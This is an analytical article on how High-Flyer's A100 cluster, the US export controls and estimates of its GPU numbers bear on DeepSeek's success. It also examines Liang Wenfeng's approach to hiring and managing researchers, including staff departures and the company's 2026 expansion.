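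GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. High-Flyer's A100s had 40 gigabytes of memory each, so it would take nine of them just to hold the model. Engineers have to split a model that large across many GPUs, which must then pass results to one another during each step, and High-Flyer had bought the wrong connections between its GPUs for this kind of work.

High-Flyer had, however, left room to add better connections between GPUs. When it turned to LLMs, it fitted NVLink bridges throughout the cluster, each joining two GPUs at full NVLink speed. An and colleagues say that this happened "as expected", but they were writing in 2024, and their claim may reflect hindsight. They also say that High-Flyer left the bridges out at first to save money and keep the system stable. A firm already planning to train something like GPT-3 would probably have bought them at the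 start.

Liang deserves credit for the more modest foresight that AI would need much more computing power, and for buying it while others were waiting for customers. By his account, the cloud companies had little reason to build large training clusters until 2022, when developers of self-driving cars wanted to rent them and could pay. An and colleagues thank their staff for four years of design, construction and operation, so the planning probably began in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. Liang never told Yu that he had built Fire-Flyer 2 for language models.

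The conversion worked fairly well. When the engineers trained a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 640 GPUs instead of 40, each training step ran about 12 times faster, compared with 16 times under perfect scaling. Faults in the bridges made up about 43% of the GPU errors logged in a year. An and colleagues judge the cluster adequate for early LLMs but say it had reached the limit of what PCIe cards could do. Their next design has one network card for every GPU, as Nvidia's newer servers do.

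### How export controls changed the stock's value

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with very fast connections. The rules covered the A100 and its successor, the H100. High-Flyer could keep the A100s it had, but its Chinese competitors could no longer order the same chip from Nvidia.

For the first year this gave High-Flyer only a limited advantage, because Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800. These calculated as fast as the restricted chips but had slower connections. The US government restricted them too in October 2023, and old stock became more valuable. In *实验物理垃圾佬的高性能 GPU 集群*, a talk on building a GPU cluster for experimental physics, Wu Yiyang (武益阳, 2025) quotes a colleague's letter complaining that quantitative finance firms had bid second-hand A100s up to 200,000 yuan each. That is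 twice what High-Flyer had paid per GPU, including the rest of the cluster. The letter is dated November with no year, and one physicist's complaint is weak evidence of market prices, but it fits Liang's description of the cards as hard currency.

Neither Liang nor Yu mentions the export controls in the 2023 interview, although Washington had imposed them seven months earlier. They weaken Liang's answer about depreciation, since old cards in China held their value partly because the controls restricted new ones. This was good luck, as he has never said that he expected a ban, and nothing in the cluster's design suggests that he did.

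### Did the stockpile explain DeepSeek's success?

After the market shock of January 2025, the 10,000 A100s became a popular explanation for how an obscure Chinese company had caught up. Xinmin Weekly reported that one media outlet had used DeepSeek's own model to write a question for Liang. The question was whether DeepSeek's low costs came from cheap computing power that High-Flyer had hoarded early, which would make them "financial resource arbitrage" rather than an advance in algorithms. The magazine thought the question covered nearly the whole controversy.

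The theory does not explain the most famous figure, the $5.58 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training its V3 model. Xinmin Weekly says that V3 was trained on 2,048 H100s, but DeepSeek's technical report specifies H800s, so the old A100s were not used. DeepSeek also calculated the figure by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, so it did not depend on what High-Flyer had paid for its hardware.

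The stockpile mattered more for all the earlier research and failed experiments, which the $5.58 million excludes. With Fire-Flyer 2, DeepSeek could begin this work in 2023 without first finding an investor. In the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had used A100s to prepare experiments on a smaller model, which is a useful but supporting role. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* also treats the 10,000 A100s as a starting point and says DeepSeek needed more to compete with OpenAI and Meta.

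V3 also disproves a common belief, which Yu passed on in 2023, that training a large model from scratch takes at least 10,000 A100s. An H800 does about three times as many calculations per second as an A100, so V3's cluster was equal to roughly 6,500 A100s.

### The estimate of 50,000

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had many more chips than it admitted. In 2024 the newsletter ChinaTalk reported a "best guess" by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs, the generation after the A100. ChinaTalk called this "orders of magnitude" more computing power than 10,000 A100s. That is an exaggeration, because five times as many chips, each about three times as fast, would have about 15 times the computing power.

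Even that assumes all the Hoppers were fast. The family includes the H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rules and which has roughly a seventh of the H100's computing power. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis broke its estimate down into about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up the rest. Weighted by computing power, these chips equal about 25,000 H100s.

Liang gave his investors a lower figure in May 2026. According to the transcript on Gelonghui, he said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series cards, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 at the start of that year, long after Patel's guess. The two men may have been counting different things, since SemiAnalysis estimated the chips DeepSeek had access to, including any it shared with High-Flyer.

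It is unclear who was closer. Liang was explaining why he needed money for chips, so he had a reason to give a low number, but misleading investors about the company's main asset would have been a serious risk. The number was sensitive, because the moderator asked the investors not to pass on details such as how many cards DeepSeek had. In the transcript, Liang also says that DeepSeek can buy some "non-compliant" (不合规) cards. He does not explain which rules he means, and one sentence in an unconfirmed, machine-made transcript is not enough to show where any of the chips came from.

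### From money to chips

In 2024, Liang blamed the chip embargo (禁运 in the Chinese text published by 暗涌, or Waves) rather than a lack of money, but he did not yet think that computing power decided everything. He told Yu that more investment does not necessarily produce more innovation, or the big companies would already have done all of it. He said China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people.

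By 2026 he had almost reversed this. He told investors that every difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent, resulted from computing resources, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. He believed that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions for Chinese models. To train one that big, he said, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting chips for research, while Huawei had promised it 16,000.

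Liang summed up DeepSeek's record as being one to two years behind the United States while using a twentieth of the computing power. The claim is loose in the original Chinese, where he calls it a "narrative" (叙事), and moments earlier he had put the gap at 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12. He cannot have meant a twentieth of all the computing power in America, because twenty times DeepSeek's 20,000 cards is 400,000, which is reasonable for one leading American laboratory but far too low for the whole country.

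He also told the investors that DeepSeek had started without much money or many cards (又没有很多卡), and that its staff were ordinary people who had done something extraordinary. Perhaps 10,000 A100s were not many compared with what OpenAI had, but Waves described High-Flyer as the only company outside China's technology giants with that many, and in 2023 Liang himself had cited its computing power as a reason to think DeepSeek could compete.

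## Hiring and managing researchers

DeepSeek had been hiring since ChatGPT took off at the end of 2022, and in May 2023 it still needed people. Yu told Liang that some investors said many of the right researchers might work only at places like OpenAI or Meta, and asked whether he would recruit abroad. He said that a company with short-term goals was right to look for people who had done the job before. He thought that over a longer period, experience mattered less than basic ability, creativity and love of the work, and that China had plenty of people with those qualities.

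High-Flyer already hired this way, filling most of its core technical posts with new graduates and people one or two years out of university. Liang explained that an experienced person will tell you without thinking how to do something, while an inexperienced one keeps trying until he finds a solution that fits the situation.

Hiring people without requiring experience makes most sense in a field where the usual answers go out of date quickly. Language models were such a field in 2023, and so few people had trained a large one that a company requiring experience would have had few candidates. Experience matters more for running 10,000 GPUs, because the same faults recur and it helps to have seen them before. DeepSeek could borrow people with that experience from High-Flyer.

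Liang gave another reason for hiring young people, perhaps unintentionally. When Yu asked whether madness driven by curiosity could last, Liang said few people can sustain it all their lives, but most can devote themselves to something when they are young without thinking about what they will get in return. If he is right, a company that hires people for their devotion should expect them to want more in return as they get older.

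### Managing by example

Liang told Yu that innovation needs as little management as possible. He said a manager should give someone important work and then not interfere. High-Flyer had no key performance indicators (KPIs), the numerical targets most companies use to judge staff. It also had no written statement of its culture, because Liang thought writing things down got in the way of innovation.

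Yu asked how Liang kept people efficient and working in the direction he wanted. Liang said High-Flyer hired people who shared its values, and that the way managers handled problems became the guideline for everyone else.

DeepSeek exercises most of its control before researchers start work. It supervises them lightly afterwards, so it has few other ways to catch a bad hire and has to choose carefully. Zimu AI (字母AI, 2026), in *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后，梁文锋的人才观是什么？*, an article on Liang's view of talent, reports that graduates went through more than six rounds of interviews at DeepSeek, compared with about four at a large Chinese technology company. They wrote code on the spot, designed a system and reproduced a research paper, and interviewers questioned them about their own experiments until they ran out of answers.

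### The two salesmen

Liang's main example came from High-Flyer's sales team. One of its two main salesmen had exported German machinery, and the other had written software for a brokerage. Neither had experience or contacts in the fund industry. They achieved nothing in their first year and began to get results in their second.

High-Flyer did not set its salespeople targets or pay them commission from the start. It encouraged them to meet people and earn their trust, because it believed clients would come to rely on an honest salesman even if he sold little at first. Liang said that by 2023 High-Flyer was perhaps the only large private fund that could concentrate on selling directly to investors, which saved it the middlemen's share. He said many rivals had tried to copy this and none had succeeded.

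Two people are a small sample, and Liang chose them as examples because they had done well. They also had a good product to sell, and a fund growing as fast as High-Flyer may not need unusual salesmen.

Even if the method did work for sales, an AI laboratory is different. A salesman who fails for a year costs little more than his salary, while a researcher with a bad idea can also use up a lot of computing time. Salesmen can work separately, but hundreds of people have to coordinate their work to release a large model. Patience is the part of the example that applies best to research, which also produces nothing for long periods. A manager who judged research by quarterly targets would stop many projects too early.

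High-Flyer's trading research is a closer comparison. Liang said that nobody on its core team, including him, had experience in quantitative investing when they started. They did have a background in AI, so the technical work was not new to them.

### Where the researchers came from

In the ChinaTalk translation of the 2024 interview, Liang described DeepSeek's staff as mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university. He said nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. He added that the world's 50 best researchers might not be in China, but perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

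Liang called the company "entirely bottom-up", and V2 gave him a good example. Its memory-saving design began when a young researcher summarised how the standard method had developed and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months making the alternative work. But management still had to decide to give the idea people and computing power.

The best outside evidence on DeepSeek's staff is from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to February 2025. They found the past employers and universities of 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had some American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year.

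Johnston and Zegart repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, with 356 authors and seven papers. Of the 271 people whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5%) had wholly Chinese careers. This supports Liang's claim that China had enough candidates. But among the 31 people credited on all seven papers, only ten had wholly Chinese careers. The V2 paper is one of the seven, so this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the V2 team had no returnees.

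Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced people. They compared its authors with the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 model, using citations and the h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each):

| | Median citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors studied | 249 | 7 |
| The 31 on all five early papers | 501 | 10 |
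| OpenAI's o1 authors | 338 | 6 |

DeepSeek's authors as a whole were about level with OpenAI's on citations. Only the 31 regular contributors were clearly ahead, and it is unfair to compare them with everyone at OpenAI. Citations are also a poor measure of experience at the time of hiring, because a new graduate who helps write a famous DeepSeek paper soon has many.

A more basic problem is that Zegart and Johnston's data confuses some researchers with others. It comes from OpenAlex, a database that matches papers to people, which is difficult because many Chinese researchers share a name. The data shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although his background was entirely local according to ChinaTalk's translation. It lists Wang Bingxuan as having stayed in America when he was working at DeepSeek, and places some authors at American medical institutions such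 as Boston Children's Hospital. Such errors add foreign jobs and other people's citations to a young researcher's record. DeepSeek's staff were therefore probably more local and less experienced than the figures suggest, which would support Liang's case.

### Half the working week

In the 2026 investor transcript, Liang still says that DeepSeek has no KPIs or written vision. He recalls that he most admired Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as a manager some twenty years earlier. He now thinks Welch was wrong about most things but right that a vision holds a large company together, and that the vision lies in what a company does, not in a slogan on the wall.

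He also says that joint projects such as releasing V4, which staff call 正事 ("proper business"), should take up no more than half of anyone's time, and that people can spend the rest on whatever they think is important. DeepSeek rarely asks for overtime, because he thinks research needs a relaxed atmosphere and because the company has deliberately taken on few tasks. According to Feng Yuchen (冯雨晨, 2026) in *DeepSeek无人创业*, a report on why DeepSeek's staff do not leave to found companies, Liang also avoids overtime because he believes that people can rarely do good work for more than six to eight hours a day, and that tired people make bad decisions that waste computing power.

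The freedom has limits. In 2024 Liang said that anyone could use the training cluster without approval, but in 2026 he said people could explore as long as the company had enough computing power. He also told the investors that about half of the core researchers were labelling data (preparing examples for a model to learn from), which is laborious work that few would choose for the free half of their week.

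Liang says that he governs by consensus. He looks first at what people want to do, and says his own steering has little effect. He also describes setting a high price for one model because he feared too much demand, which made the team unhappy. When he cut the price to a quarter, people cheered in the company's group chat. The team clearly shared a wish to make the model cheap, but Liang set both prices himself, so the consensus had limits.

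In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek had no hierarchy and no separate departments. Two years later he told investors that the company would need departments, some with a fairly strict hierarchy, and that he was already making the change because many things could not move forward without it. The research team has kept more of the old arrangement. As of November 2026, Feng Yuchen describes it as having roughly two levels, Liang and everyone else, and no formal performance reviews.

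### Departures

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's team protected it from competitors, because the company published its methods. Rivals then began to hire members of the team. Feng Yuchen lists four well-known departures in six months. Luo Fuli went to run Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory in November 2025, and Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent's model team at the end of that year. Ruan Chong became chief scientist of a self-driving company in January 2026. Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, went to ByteDance that April to help lead its work on agents.

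DeepSeek was unusually open about departures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its spring flagship, lists its authors alphabetically by first name and marks those who had left. Zimu AI counts ten out of nearly 300, or about 3%. That share is small, but it excludes anyone who left before working on V4, and the ten had worked on some of DeepSeek's most important research, including its base models and reasoning. Guo's departure alone was a considerable loss. He was an author on all five papers that Zegart and Johnston studied, and DeepSeek had named him a core contributor to two of them.

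Liang later described the stability of his team as DeepSeek's greatest and perhaps only core interest. He told investors that the company would certainly achieve AGI sooner or later if nobody left. He thought the share options that came with the 2026 financing had removed much of the risk of people leaving. He said that if the oldest and most important employees stayed, the others would too, even with fewer options, because they had not come only for the money.

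So far he seems to have been right. Feng Yuchen reports very few departures since the first round. She points out that DeepSeek has only a few hundred employees and a valuation of more than 500 billion yuan, and that its many investors now have good reason not to poach from it. This is a more ordinary way of keeping people than the one Liang described in 2023. The people DeepSeek had hired without experience had since gained it, rivals badly wanted them, and competition for them had become very expensive. According to Zimu AI, ByteDance's top graduate scheme paid about 1.5 million yuan a year in 2024 and over 6 million for some core jobs in 2026.

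### Doubling the staff

On 25 June 2026, nine days after the new money arrived, DeepSeek advertised 33 kinds of job. *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* (Hale, 2026) reported its plan to "at least double the size of every department". In one advertisement, DeepSeek sought exceptional people from any field and counted an unconventional career as an advantage, which fits the 2023 rule well. Other advertisements don't fit it. A recruiter told Zimu AI that DeepSeek used to accept anyone with an excellent record, but now often wanted deep knowledge of one narrow area.

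The new team for DeepSeek's Harness tool departs further from the rule. Its head is Cui Tianyi, a former engineer at the trading firm Jane Street. Chow (2026) reported his arrival in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*. Cui asked that the team's researchers have at least two years of research experience. In September he announced about 150 more jobs for engineers with two to ten years of experience. Tao (2026) notes in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that none of these jobs was in AI research.

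Liang has not exactly broken his rule. He told Yu that High-Flyer did not deliberately avoid experienced people, and that they were the right choice for short-term goals. Keeping a service running for millions of users is that kind of work, and DeepSeek has much more of it than it did in 2023.

The expansion also strains DeepSeek's interview process. In July 2026 Li Bojie, an engineer from the first intake of Huawei's "genius youth" scheme, published a complaint about his interview. In Zimu AI's retelling, he passed the written test, heard nothing for half a month and had to ask repeatedly before DeepSeek arranged an interview. The interviewer then suspected him of copying code, and Li took offence and ended the interview. Zimu AI does not say who was right, and one candidate's account is not enough to establish how DeepSeek treats others. But delays and misjudgements will hurt a company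 that relies so heavily on its interviews and is trying to double in size.

Managing by example also gets harder as the staff grows. A few dozen people can watch how Liang makes decisions, but in a staff of several hundred, most will have to learn his approach from someone else.

### Did the culture cause the success?

One company's success cannot show which of its habits caused it, though many people concluded from R1 that Liang's methods worked. *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang* (Burleigh, 2025) credited his unconventional leadership and his young recruits. But DeepSeek also had a rich parent company and 10,000 GPUs, and a laboratory with the same culture but neither of those might have failed without anyone hearing of it. Hiring bright graduates is also common, as ByteDance's salaries show. If DeepSeek had an advantage, it more likely came from the freedom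 it gave them, which is much harder to measure from outside.

In 2026 DeepSeek is adding departments and experienced staff while also acquiring far more money and chips. If its research gets worse, that will not settle whether its old methods were better, because nobody will be able to separate the effects of these changes.

Yu wrote that people at High-Flyer attributed its growth to hiring inexperienced people with potential and giving them a culture that allowed innovation. When she asked Liang whether the hiring rule was one of the secrets of High-Flyer's success, he said it was part of the culture, but he could not call it the secret. By 2026 he was less cautious, and told investors that DeepSeek's advantage lay in how a shared vision organised and motivated its staff.
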